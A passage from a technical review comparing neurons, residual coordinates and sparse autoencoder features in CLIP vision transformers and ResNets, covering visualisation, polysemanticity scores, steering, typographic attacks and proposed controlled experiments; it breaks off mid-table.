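In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) tried feature visualisation at several sites in ViTs. For each unit, they optimised an image to maximise the unit's activation, summed over all patches. At each step they shifted the image, changed its colours and added noise, which helps prevent meaningless high-frequency patterns.

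This worked for the MLP's hidden layer after the GELU. For example, one unit in layer 5 gave a picture that looked like gravel. The photograph that activated it most showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the unit was active on the gravel but not on the lizard. Queries, keys and values gave mostly high-frequency patterns that the researchers could not interpret. The inputs to the attention layers, which are the normalised residual stream, gave roughly meaningful pictures in early layers but tangled ones in deeper layers.

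Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the difference to width. They argue that a vector of 768 numbers has to represent more features than it has coordinates, whereas 3,072 hidden units leave room to separate them. The automated scores offer some support, since wider convolutional and linear layers scored higher on average, though width may be correlated with depth or other properties. But the hidden layer is also the only one of these sites with an elementwise nonlinearity, so its privileged axes would explain the result equally well. Visualising random directions in the hidden layer would help distinguish the two explanations, because these directions lie in the same space but aren't aligned with the axes on which the GELU acts. If their pictures were as clear as those of single neurons, width would be the better explanation.

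Zimmermann and colleagues chose not to show participants visualisations of ViT units, because one step of the visualisation method adds large-scale noise to the image. They thought this made the method close to a random search for activating images, and without the noise the results became unintelligible again. The human scores for ViTs therefore come only from photographs. For the convolutional networks, where they tested both, photographs helped people more than visualisations did.

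The photographs are also the better evidence of how CLIP training changes a ViT. Ghiasi and colleagues found units for single objects or common backgrounds in ViTs trained only to classify, and units for broader categories in CLIP-ViTs. One CLIP-ViT unit in layer 10 responded to skulls, tombstones, zombies and bloody weapons, and another to disco balls, loudspeakers, a record player and a performer. Other units seemed to match caption phrases, such as "from above", or many copies of the same thing. These resemble the topic neurons that Goh and colleagues described in CLIP-ResNets.

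The examples show that such neurons exist in a CLIP-ViT's MLPs, but not how common they are. Ghiasi and colleagues chose them by eye and gave no count for either kind of ViT. It is also hard to tell whether a unit for "many copies of the same thing" reflects a word in captions or a repeated texture.

In both architectures, visualisations progress from edges and textures in early layers to objects in later ones. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) reports that ViTs tend to learn colours and patterns first and objects later. In *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022), Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues found rich semantic detail already in a ViT's first embeddings, which they say is not the case in convolutional networks. But this finding is about whole embedding vectors, which can carry information that no single coordinate shows clearly.

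### Are ViT neurons more polysemantic?

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) states that ViTs are more polysemantic than convolutional networks. Two of the three works it cites for this are papers by Elhage and colleagues, on transformer circuits in language models (2021) and on toy models of superposition (2022). Both give reasons to expect polysemantic neurons in transformers, but neither reports measurements comparing ViTs with convolutional networks.

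The third, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), is more relevant because it introduces a way to measure polysemanticity. The method turns the images that best represent a unit into vectors that capture their meaning, then checks whether those images cover several distinct subjects. A user study tested how well this and related measures agree with human perception. Such a measure could support the claim, but only if it were applied to comparable sites in both architectures. Kim and colleagues don't name the layers or networks they have in mind, so the citation doesn't show that MLP neurons after GELU are more polysemantic than channels after ReLU.

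Their own experiments don't compare the two encoders, since they include no convolutional network. In blind ratings, people found directions from sparse autoencoders easier to interpret than a ViT's raw units, which appear to be residual coordinates, not MLP neurons.

The two-choice scores can't settle the question either, because a polysemantic unit can score very well. Suppose a unit's nine strongest images show five cars and four boats, and its nine weakest show flowers. Almost everyone would choose a new boat over a new flower. A unit that responds to only one property, such as a subtle texture, could also score badly because people don't notice that property. The automated version has a similar weakness, although averaging the similarity over cars and boats would somewhat lower the score of the unit in the example.

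### What a high score can hide

People can also answer correctly without understanding what activates the unit. If all the weakly activating images are dark, they only need to notice that one of the two middle images is dark and choose the other. A randomly initialised ResNet-50 scored above chance in the automated test, apparently because its units were sensitive to colour. The average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate, so a network can have units that are very easy to interpret before it has learned much. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that simple detectors for colours and shapes appear first and later give way to more complex ones.

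Both studies averaged each convolutional channel's activation over all positions in the image, which affects the choice of examples. On a 7 by 7 grid, a channel that responds to lighthouses might have a value of 10 at one position and 0 elsewhere, for an average of about 0.2. A picture with no lighthouse would rank higher if it raised the channel to 0.5 everywhere. Participants might then see a background texture, while someone who ranked pictures by their strongest single activation would see lighthouses.

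The most serious limitation is that the images come from the far ends of each unit's range. The researchers took the examples for each unit's strong side from its top 200 images out of about 1.3 million in ImageNet's training set, which is the top 0.02%. Zimmermann and colleagues also ran a harder version, in which the two middle images came from less extreme parts of the range while the reference images stayed the same. Correct answers dropped sharply even when the strongly activating image was at the 99th percentile. With visualisations as the examples, people did little better than guessing.

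The units that were easiest to understand at the extremes did not reliably stay easy. This fits Goh and colleagues' finding that the East Africa neuron's medium activations had a different theme from its strongest ones. The harder test included the CLIP ResNet-50 and the ordinary ResNet-50 but no ViT, so it remains unclear whether a CLIP-ViT's neurons would become hard to understand as quickly.

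## Do sparse autoencoder features work better than neurons?

A sparse autoencoder learns a new set of directions, usually called features, from a layer's activations. Several studies of CLIP-ViTs report that these features work better than neurons, sometimes by a wide margin. However, the "neurons" in these studies are coordinates of the residual stream or the final embedding, where the architecture doesn't favor any particular axes. Outperforming those coordinates is a weaker result than outperforming the neurons in the MLPs.

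### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train after the encoder itself is finished. It takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ numbers, turns it into a longer list $f$ of feature activations, most of which are zero, and tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, give the simplest version as

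$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_j f_j\,n_j.$$

Each $n_j$ is a learned direction in the layer's space, and $f_j$ is the amount of it in $x$. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|.$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises large or numerous activations, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The directions $n_j$ usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making every $n_j$ longer and every $f_j$ smaller.

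Suppose a layer has two coordinates, $b$ is zero, and lighthouses lie along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. A picture of a lighthouse gives $x = (3, 4)$. Describing $x$ along the native axes takes two coefficients, 3 and 4, which add up to 7. Describing it along the lighthouse direction takes only one, 5, because $5 \cdot (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$. Both descriptions are exact, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the lighthouse direction.

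The penalty also shrinks the activation slightly. If the activation is $a$, the loss is $(5 - a)^2 + 0.1a$, which is lowest at 4.95 instead of 5. A common variant called TopK avoids this by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

The native axes have no special role in this loss. If we rotate a layer's activations and rotate $b$, the encoder weights and the directions $n_j$ with them, both terms stay the same. The method is therefore a natural choice for a transformer's residual stream, where the architecture gives us no reason to look along the axes. It can also learn more features than the layer has dimensions, so it can handle superposition.

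Sparse autoencoders reconstruct CLIP's activations only approximately. With about 20 active features per image, those of Pach and colleagues explained 64% to 79% of the variance. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on ViT-B/32. They found that image patches typically activated 300 to 700 features, compared with 20 to 50 for words in the language model GPT-2. That is about 1% of the features, but each patch's activation vector has only 768 numbers, so the autoencoder's description is hardly shorter than the original.

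### Scoring features for monosemanticity

Pach and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the class token's vector in CLIP ViT-L/14, taken from the residual stream after four different layers and from the final projection into the shared space. Their baseline, "No SAE", consists of the raw coordinates at the same five places. These coordinates are not MLP neurons.

They wanted to measure whether the images that activate a unit resemble one another. For each unit, they rescaled its activations over a large set of images so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. If $\tilde{a}_n$ is the rescaled activation for image $n$, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate image encoder, the MonoSemanticity score is the weighted average

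$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}.$$

(Their printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but this couldn't produce the scores near 1 that they report.)

As a check on the score, people looked at the top 16 images for each of two units and said which set was more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was only slightly better than chance when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% when they differed by more than 0.5.

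With DINOv2 as the separate encoder, the raw coordinates averaged 0.0135 at all five places, and even the best score rounded to 0.01. The features averaged between 0.03 and 0.23, depending on the layer and the autoencoder, and the best feature in each autoencoder scored at least 0.57. Even when an autoencoder for the final embedding had exactly as many features as the embedding had coordinates, about 90% of the features scored higher than the raw coordinates.

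The raw coordinates score very low, but so would almost any unit that is active on every image. A residual coordinate takes both positive and negative values, so after rescaling, an ordinary image gets a value near the middle of the range instead of 0. Suppose a coordinate has the value 1 for lighthouses, which make up 1% of the images, and 0.5 for everything else. Pairs of lighthouses then get only about 0.04% of the total weight. Even if all the lighthouse pictures were identical, they would raise the score by only about 0.0004. With the same identical pictures, the coordinate would score 1 if every other image had the value 0.

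An autoencoder sets most activations to exactly zero, so its features don't have this problem. The comparison therefore reflects both which direction a unit measures and whether weak activations count. Within the autoencoders, tightening the sparsity limit from 50 active features per image to one was enough to raise the average score from 0.07 to 0.37, while the explained variance fell from 75% to 31%.

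A fairer baseline would keep each raw coordinate's values on its top 2% of images and set the rest to zero. A feature is active about that often when 20 of 1,024 are active at a time. Comparing features with random directions under the same cut-off would then show how much of the remaining gap comes from learning. I expect features would keep an advantage, but probably a much smaller one.

### Changing what CLIP sees

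Interventions avoid the problem with weak activations because they test how a feature affects the output. *Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025), which includes autoencoders trained on a CLIP ViT-B/16, gives an example of a feature that responds to patches of blue feathers. Suppressing the feature's direction makes a classifier less likely to choose blue-feathered species.

Pach and colleagues intervened on LLaVA, a language model that receives images through a CLIP-ViT. They gave it a blank white picture, asked for a short love poem, and raised the value of a "pencil" feature at every patch. As the value increased, the poem's subject shifted to pencils. They also steered 1,000 features one at a time and asked for a one-word description of the picture. The average similarity between the answer and the feature's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, a random image and class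 name score 0.185, and a correct pair scores 0.283. This is good evidence that many features carry usable content, but it doesn't show that features work better than raw coordinates, which the test didn't include.

Joseph and colleagues did make that comparison, using the residual coordinates of ViT-B/32 as their "neurons". They set one feature or coordinate to a fixed value at every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. If $P_i(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ for image $i$ before steering and $\tilde{P}_i(v)$ the probability afterwards, their steerability score is in essence

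$$S = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \sum_{v} \big(\tilde{P}_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of images. If steering moves all the probability evenly onto $n$ words that had almost none before, each word gains $1/n$, and the score is about $n \cdot (1/n)^2 = 1/n$. A feature that always produces "dragon" scores close to 1. The threshold for calling a feature steerable was 0.1, which corresponds to ten equally likely words.

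In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features (11%) passed, and about 100 of them moved nearly all the probability to one concept. Joseph and colleagues reported that 10% to 15% of both features and neurons passed across the deeper layers. A random feature is therefore about as likely to be steerable as a random residual coordinate. But there are far more features than coordinates, so these rates give about 5,400 steerable features (11% of 49,152) and 115 steerable coordinates (15% of 768).

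The researchers also counted how many of the 5,000 words they could reach by steering a quarter of the units in the last layer. They reached about 550 words with features and about 50 with coordinates. But a quarter of the units is about 12,000 features and only 192 coordinates, so they steered 64 times as many units to reach 11 times as many words. Some units in a larger set will inevitably reach the same words, so this doesn't mean that coordinates are better one for one. The comparison needs a control that steers along 12,000 random directions, which would probably also reach more words than 192 coordinates. Only the difference between random directions and features would show what the autoencoder had learned.

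A feature with a high steerability score can also promote more than one concept. Joseph and colleagues point out that a feature that equally promotes "carrot" and "organization" gets the same score as one that promotes two closely related words.

### Removing unwanted information

Joseph and colleagues also tested whether silencing features could stop CLIP from relying on misleading cues. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, they silenced features related to blond hair while CLIP classified gender. At best, this raised accuracy for the lowest-accuracy group from 77.8% to 81.1%. Silencing residual coordinates chosen in the same way raised it to at most 78.9%.

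The gap between features and coordinates is smaller than it looks. All the percentages for this group are multiples of 1/180, which suggests that it contains 180 pictures. If so, using features got six more pictures right than the original model did, and using coordinates got two more right. The researchers could also choose among several autoencoders for each layer but had only one set of coordinates, so features had more chances of a lucky result.

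In a second version of the test, which allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to four points, features reached 86.7% and coordinates 80.6%. The contrast was clearer on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Silencing background features raised accuracy for the worst group from 22.4% to 36.6%, while silencing coordinates had no effect at any layer. We would expect this if information about the background is spread over many residual coordinates, because silencing enough of them to remove it would also remove much other information.

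Features also helped reduce errors caused by misleading words written on images. Silencing 495 features in the last layer, about 1% of the total, raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on one benchmark, with smaller gains on two others. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.7 points. The published results don't include the same test on individual coordinates.

### The residual replacement model

Kim and colleagues traced how features combine from layer to layer. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of three transformers: a ViT-B/16 trained to classify, DINOv2, and a CLIP ViT-B/16. Their residual replacement model replaces the residual vector at every layer with features plus an error term for whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. This produces a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges measure how strongly one feature influences another in the next layer.

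To estimate the strength of an edge from feature $u$ to feature $d$, they multiply three quantities:

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\cdot\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,\cdot\,(u - u').$$

Here $m$ is the score for the class of interest, relative to the average class, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. The first factor is how much a change in $d$ affects the class score, the second is how much a change in $u$ affects $d$, and the third is how unusual $u$ is on this image. The method builds a circuit by starting from the features that matter most in the last layer and repeatedly adding the features in the previous layer with the strongest edges to those already chosen.

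In the supervised ViT, the circuit for an image of a Granny Smith apple begins with features for green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and for round fruit in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9. This is easy to follow, but we also need to know how much of the network's behaviour such a circuit explains. Kim and colleagues measured its faithfulness,

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{empty})},$$

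which is 0 if the circuit does no better than having no nodes at all and 1 if it reproduces the full model's score. They averaged this over circuits of many sizes and compared features with neurons:

| Model | Features | Neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 94.1% | 61.4% | 24.9% |
| DINOv2 | 85.1% | 42.8% | 24.7% |
| CLIP | 82.3% | 32.4% | 25.0% |

The neurons are presumably coordinates of the residual stream, since the whole method works on it. In CLIP, choosing them carefully was barely better than choosing them at random. By contrast, in Robinson and Bonner's brain comparison, CLIP-trained ViTs had more specialised coordinates than a supervised one. The two results are compatible, since how useful the axes seem can depend on the task. A few coordinates may be enough to predict brain activity without being enough to identify an ImageNet class.

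The error term may have given features an advantage. It can be a node in a feature circuit even though it stands for a whole vector rather than a single direction, and a circuit of coordinates has no equivalent node. The 50-point gap in CLIP is probably too large for this to explain fully, but reporting the results without error nodes would settle the matter.

Features also scored higher in the same study's blind ratings. The raters judged the strongest examples and didn't see the weak activations that distort the monosemanticity score. Features therefore seem more readable than residual coordinates, even if the score exaggerates the difference.

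### Features depend on the autoencoder

A trained CLIP-ViT's MLP neurons are fixed, so two researchers who look up the same neuron will study the same thing. A sparse autoencoder feature depends not only on the model but also on the autoencoder's starting weights, size and sparsity setting. Among the limitations of the method, Kim and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who find that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and Leask and colleagues (2025), who conclude that sparse autoencoders don't find canonical units of analysis.

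The effect of size also appears in CLIP, which those two studies didn't examine. Pach and colleagues found that the best monosemanticity score generally rose as they made the autoencoder wider, up to 1.00 at 64 times the original width. The average score stopped improving much earlier and then fell. At the largest widths, a few features may respond only to a handful of nearly identical pictures, which is enough to give them a perfect score but doesn't make them very useful.

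Size also affects how broad the concepts are. Pach and colleagues used a nested autoencoder on photographs of plants and animals. It has to reconstruct its input reasonably well from its first few features, then again from a larger group that includes them, and so on. They matched the number of features in each group to the number of categories at a level of biological classification, from 3 kingdoms to 1,536 families. Features in the largest group tended to respond to species that were more closely related to each other than features in the smallest group did, although the trend wasn't perfectly regular.

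A small autoencoder might therefore have one feature for birds where a large one has separate features for owls, gulls and ducks. Both can describe the same activations accurately, so a count such as "ViT-B/32 has about 5,400 steerable features in its last layer" depends on the particular autoencoder as well as the encoder. Counting features would not be a good way to compare a CLIP-ResNet with a CLIP-ViT unless the result held across many autoencoder settings.

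### The case for MLP neurons

In a CLIP-ViT, the MLP neurons are the natural comparison for learned features because their axes are privileged by construction and they are numerous. A dictionary of 49,152 features has 64 times as many features as ViT-B/32 has residual coordinates, but only a third more than the 36,864 MLP neurons in the whole encoder. MLP neurons can also have sparse effects. Gandelsman and colleagues found that a typical neuron had a significant second-order effect on less than 2% of images, about as rare as an active feature in some of the autoencoders above.

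For language models, Arora and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from autoencoder features. If the same is true of CLIP, much of the gap that Kim and colleagues measured could come from using residual stream coordinates as the baseline instead of MLP neurons. An MLP neuron's direction in the residual stream usually involves many coordinates, so a circuit could need hundreds of them to express the same information as one MLP neuron.

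A sparse circuit can still contain neurons that are hard to label. Neuron 2914 of ViT-B/32 responds to yachts and convertibles, among other things, so it could belong to a small circuit for yachts without responding only to yachts. De Varda and colleagues make a similar point about language models, where a unit can respond to several things and still be more selective for particular information than a random combination of units could be. Polysemantic neurons are a reason to try autoencoders, but they don't show that the neurons' axes are arbitrary.

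Pach, Joseph, Kim and their colleagues show that features have advantages over the unprivileged coordinates of CLIP-ViTs, particularly for building circuits and removing background information. They don't test whether features work better than MLP neurons. To test this, one could repeat Joseph's steering experiment on an MLP's hidden units, using equal numbers of neurons, features and random directions. One could also build Kim's circuits with MLP neurons as nodes, allowing the same number of nodes in each circuit.

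All three studies also leave out the CLIP-ResNets, where neurons would be a stronger baseline for features because the residual stream itself consists of neurons. Autoencoders can still be useful in a convolutional network. Joseph and colleagues mention that Gorton (2024) used them on InceptionV1 to find previously unknown curve detectors. In RN50x4, where Goh and colleagues judged 76% of their sampled neurons interpretable, the most interesting concepts to look for with an autoencoder may be those without a neuron of their own, such as San Francisco.

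## Which findings about neurons carry over from ResNet to ViT encoders?

The spider neuron of RN50x4 responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". We could draw several conclusions from this, from a modest one about what CLIP represents to an ambitious one about how to describe the whole encoder. Each needs its own evidence, and some could hold for a CLIP-ViT even if others do not.

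| Conclusion | What it requires | Does it carry over to CLIP-ViTs? |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder represents a subject across photographs, drawings and text | A direction that responds to all three | Yes, at least in the final image vector |
| One neuron represents the subject | A neuron whose axis lies close to that direction | Plausible for some MLP neurons, on indirect evidence |
| Such neurons are common | Many subjects with an axis of their own | Unclear, and the share depends on model size |
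| Ablating the neuron removes the subject | No other unit with the same information, and no repair by later layers | Unlikely |
| A labelled list of neurons describes the encoder | Accurate labels that together cover what the encoder uses | No, because attention heads do part of the work |

An encoder can represent a subject without having a unit for it. Suppose a lighthouse, in any form, shifts a vector of 768 numbers by 10 along some direction, and the rest of the image adds random variation with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate. Anyone who knows that direction can tell almost perfectly which images contain a lighthouse. But if the direction is spread evenly over the coordinates, each one shifts by only $10/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.36$. The best cut-off on a single coordinate would then sort a balanced set of images correctly about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

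### Written words in both encoders

The best evidence that CLIP-ViTs connect things with their written names comes from typographic attacks, in which adding a word to a picture makes the encoder classify the picture as whatever the word names. Goh and colleagues showed that these attacks work on CLIP-ResNets, both when CLIP compares images with captions and when a linear classifier is applied to the encoder's activations.

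A multimodal neuron would help explain the attack. If the word "spider" in an image raises neuron 244's activation just as a photograph of a spider does, later layers can't distinguish the two from that activation alone. But an encoder can be vulnerable to the attack without having any such neuron, so vulnerability doesn't show that it has one.

CLIP-ViTs are also vulnerable to typographic attacks. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote wrong class names on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, which lowered the accuracy of an OpenCLIP ViT-B from 74.4% to 46.9%. To have this effect, the word must push the image vector towards the caption for the thing it names, as a picture of that thing would. The word and the picture therefore share a direction in the final embedding, which has no privileged basis in either the ResNet or the ViT. Drawings fit the same pattern, since the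 robust CLIP encoders that Crabbé and colleagues studied, including ViTs, keep much of their accuracy on sketches.

An encoder can represent a word and a picture differently even when they share a direction. Hufe and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the class token of the altered pictures, some to name the object and others to name the written word. At the last layer, the word classifiers were more than 99% accurate for every model from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG. The object classifiers improved gradually across layers, while the word classifiers did poorly in early layers and improved sharply in the second half. Information about objects and written words thus seems to reach the class token in different ways.

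### The attention heads that pass on text

To find out how the word gets there, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs. For each attention head, they measured how much of the class token's attention to the patches fell on the text. In ViT-B, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The word classifiers began to improve rapidly only after these heads.

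The researchers then switched heads off, starting with the highest score. They kept a change if it improved accuracy on the altered pictures, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point. They switched off at most 10.1% of any model's heads. In ViT-B, this raised accuracy on the altered pictures from 46.9% to 66.8%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures rose slightly, from 74.4% to 75.0%. The gap between the two shrank from about 27 points to 8. Some of the remaining gap may be due to words covering part of the object.

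Where a head attends doesn't tell us what information it passes on. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, therefore learned a separate set of sparse features for each head in five CLIP-ViTs. Some features responded to images that look alike, such as pictures of Siamese cats, and others to images that shared only similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Each head's features were overwhelmingly of one type. Redirecting attention away from the patches in the heads with lettering features improved accuracy under typographic attack by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1%. Liu and colleagues conclude that individual heads are the right unit for separating text processing from other visual processing.

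Different heads can detect a spider and its written name and still add to the same class token, so this does not rule out a neuron that responds to both. Suppose one head adds the vector $(2, 1)$ when it detects a spider, and another adds $(1, 2)$ when it detects the word. Both vectors have a component of about 2.1 along the diagonal, so a caption vector pointing in that direction would match either image.

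These results don't rule out multimodal neurons in a CLIP-ViT. The heads carry information from the patches to the class token, and MLP neurons at those patches may have detected the word first. Switching the heads off leaves the patch vectors unchanged, and Hufe and colleagues warn that models such as LLaVA, which take these vectors as input, could still receive the text. They also found that MLPs tended to lower the accuracy of their classifiers, but measured this only at the class token. Liu and colleagues select the heads at the text-reading extreme and leave those in the middle unassigned, and these could well include heads with features for both a thing and its name.

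### Matching neurons across designs

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) comes closer to looking for the same neuron in both designs. It matches units across five image encoders: a CLIP ResNet-50, two other ResNet-50s, and two vision transformers (DINO and MAE) trained without captions. The pictures come from an image generator, whose units are also included in the comparison.

The method reads activations after each ReLU or GELU, so the transformer units are MLP neurons. Each unit produces an activation map for each picture. The method resizes these maps to a common grid and computes the correlation between two units across all positions in 1,600 pictures. A generator unit and an encoder unit match if each is among the other's five most correlated units. If a generator unit has a match in every encoder, it and its matches are called Rosetta neurons. After grouping near-duplicates, the researchers typically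 found about 50 shared concepts in a set of pictures, including heads, hands, fish, outlines and shading.

Some channels of a CLIP-ResNet therefore have counterparts among the MLP neurons of transformers. But neither of those transformers is a CLIP encoder, and the shared concepts are mostly parts and visual properties rather than people or places that a neuron recognises in any medium. The researchers also used matched units to turn sketches and cartoons into realistic pictures with a similar layout. This suggests that some units respond to the same parts in drawings as in photographs, though the researchers didn't test written words.

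Nor did they test rotated axes, so we don't know how many of the 50 concepts depend on the neurons' own axes.

The examples from CLIP-ViTs are suggestive but less systematic. They include Ghiasi and colleagues' neuron for skulls and tombstones and Gandelsman and colleagues' winter neuron. The 2021 work tested the same neuron on photographs, drawings and written names of one subject, but neither of these studies did.

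### The share of clear neurons depends on size

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied a stricter version of the matching method to CLIP-ViTs. They compared MLP neurons in OpenCLIP models of several sizes with neurons in image generators that are also transformers. Two neurons now had to be each other's single best partner over 50,000 generated pictures. The number of shared neurons $R$ grew with the total number of neurons $N$ roughly as

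$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7.$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, a model with 15 times as many neurons has about five times as many shared neurons, so the fraction of its neurons that are shared is about a third as large.

Untrained networks produced few matches. Shuffling one trained network's activations, so that they no longer corresponded to the other's by picture and position, left only about 20 to 100 matches. These results are good evidence that the matches reflect what the networks learned. But both controls compare only individual neurons, so they don't show that neurons match better than other directions would.

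The researchers also asked a vision-language model, GPT-5.4, whether the 20 images that most strongly activated a neuron shared a single visual feature. In larger OpenCLIP models, it answered yes more often for shared neurons and less often for the rest. Its judgement is imperfect but informative. In a separate test, it looked at the images that most strongly activated a neuron and predicted which of ten new images would activate it. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

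Dravid and colleagues explain the trend as a competition for neurons. They rank features by importance, give the feature of rank $r$ the importance $r^{-\beta}$, and let $s_r$ measure how much it dominates its clearest neuron. More precisely, $s_r$ is the variance the feature causes in that neuron divided by the variance from everything else. The network then maximises

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta}\log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

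where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a clear neuron even clearer brings little benefit. The solution is

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0,$$

and zero for less important features. The cut-off $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, so the observed exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.67. If $r_0$ is 1,000, feature 100 has a value of about 45 and clearly dominates its neuron. Feature 900 has a value of only 0.2, and feature 1,100 has no neuron of its own, although the network may still represent it as part of a mixture.

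On this account, ViT-B/32 may have no neuron for a subject that has one in a larger ViT. If RN50x4 has a neuron for a subject and ViT-B/32 doesn't, the reason could be the number of neurons or how useful the subject was in training, rather than the architecture. However, this model is built on the assumption that clear features align with neurons rather than other directions, so its good fit isn't evidence for privileged axes. Training also matters. Dravid and colleagues found no clear trend in DINOv3, whose training places extra constraints on its intermediate layers.

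### Does ablating a neuron remove the subject?

Goh and colleagues showed that raising an emotion neuron's activation can raise the score for a word, but we can only find out whether the score depends on that neuron by ablating it.

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* describes an ablation test in a transformer, though not in a CLIP encoder. An image encoder that had learned without language fed its output through one linear map into GPT-J, a language model that had learned only from text. Together they wrote captions for images. The researchers gave each neuron $k$ in GPT-J's MLPs a score for its contribution to a word in the caption:

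$$g_k = z_k\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_k}.$$

Here $z_k$ is the neuron's value and $y$ is the model's score for the word. A neuron ranks highly if its value is large and a small change in it would strongly affect the word's score. Ablating the top 6,400 neurons, about 1.4% of the total, reduced the word's probability by 80% on average, while ablating the same number of random neurons from the same layers hardly affected it. The highest-ranked neurons also marked the named object in the image better than random neurons did.

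The neurons in a transformer's MLPs can therefore connect images with words even when the image and language parts were trained separately. But these neurons are "multimodal" in a different sense, because they turn the content of an image into related words. The study didn't test whether they also respond to drawings or to writing in a picture. It also ablated thousands of neurons at a time, choosing a new set for each image and word, so it doesn't show that any single neuron is necessary.

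Random neurons are a weak control because the researchers selected the ablated neurons for their effect on the same word they then measured. Rotated axes would be a better control. The sum of all the $g_k$ in a layer is the dot product of the activations and the gradient, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so rotation can change only how the total is divided among the axes. If ablating the top 1.4% of rotated axes did much less damage than ablating the top 1.4% of neurons, we would know that the effect is concentrated in neurons in particular.

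Removing one neuron from a CLIP-ViT will probably not remove the model's representation of a subject, since ViT-B/32 kept most of its accuracy even when Gandelsman and colleagues ablated all the neurons in layer 9. The last layer of a CLIP-ResNet has no later blocks to compensate for a removed neuron, but several of its channels may still carry the same information.

### What a list of neurons leaves out

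Labels for every neuron in the last layer of RN50x4 would explain more of the image vector than equally accurate labels for every neuron in any one MLP of a CLIP-ViT. The ResNet's whole image vector depends on that layer, whereas in a CLIP-ViT the residual stream carries information around every MLP, and the attention heads write to it directly. A list of MLP neurons would leave out the text-reading heads, which can change accuracy by 20 points. Dravid and colleagues also warn that attention heads, circuits and subspaces may perform computations that matching neurons can't reveal.

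Even in the ResNet, the list would have no entry for subjects without a neuron of their own, such as San Francisco.

### A matched experiment

A direct test would compare encoders that differ in little except architecture. Radford and colleagues trained their ResNets and ViTs on the same data, so RN50x4 and a ViT of similar accuracy would be a good start. Smaller encoders trained from several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. The test would compare the ResNet's channels after each ReLU with the ViT's MLP neurons after GELU and its residual coordinates.

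For each of a few hundred subjects, the test needs photographs, drawings and images of the written name. It also needs distractors in each form, including similar words such as "Philip" and "Philippines". Let $A_f(u)$ be the probability that a random image of the subject in form $f$ activates unit $u$ more than a random distractor in the same form does. Guessing corresponds to 0.5. The unit's score would be

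$$m(u) = \min\big(A_{\text{photo}}(u),\, A_{\text{drawing}}(u),\, A_{\text{text}}(u)\big).$$

A unit with values of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.55 scores 0.55, so high values on pictures can't make up for a low value on words. The researchers would use half of the images to pick the best unit for each subject and the other half to score it.

The next step would be to rotate the axes at each site and repeat the whole search. The best of 36,864 MLP neurons will score higher by luck than the best of 2,560 channels, and only a comparison with the same number of rotated axes at the same site removes that advantage. Putting all coordinates on the same scale before the rotation would keep outliers from distorting the comparison. For neurons, another control would rotate the values before the ReLU or GELU, so that the new axes also pass through a nonlinearity.

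A linear classifier trained on photographs alone and tested on drawings and words would show whether any direction represents the subject across forms. If it succeeds, the comparison of native and rotated axes has a clear interpretation:

| ResNet channels | ViT MLP neurons | ViT residual coordinates | What it would mean |
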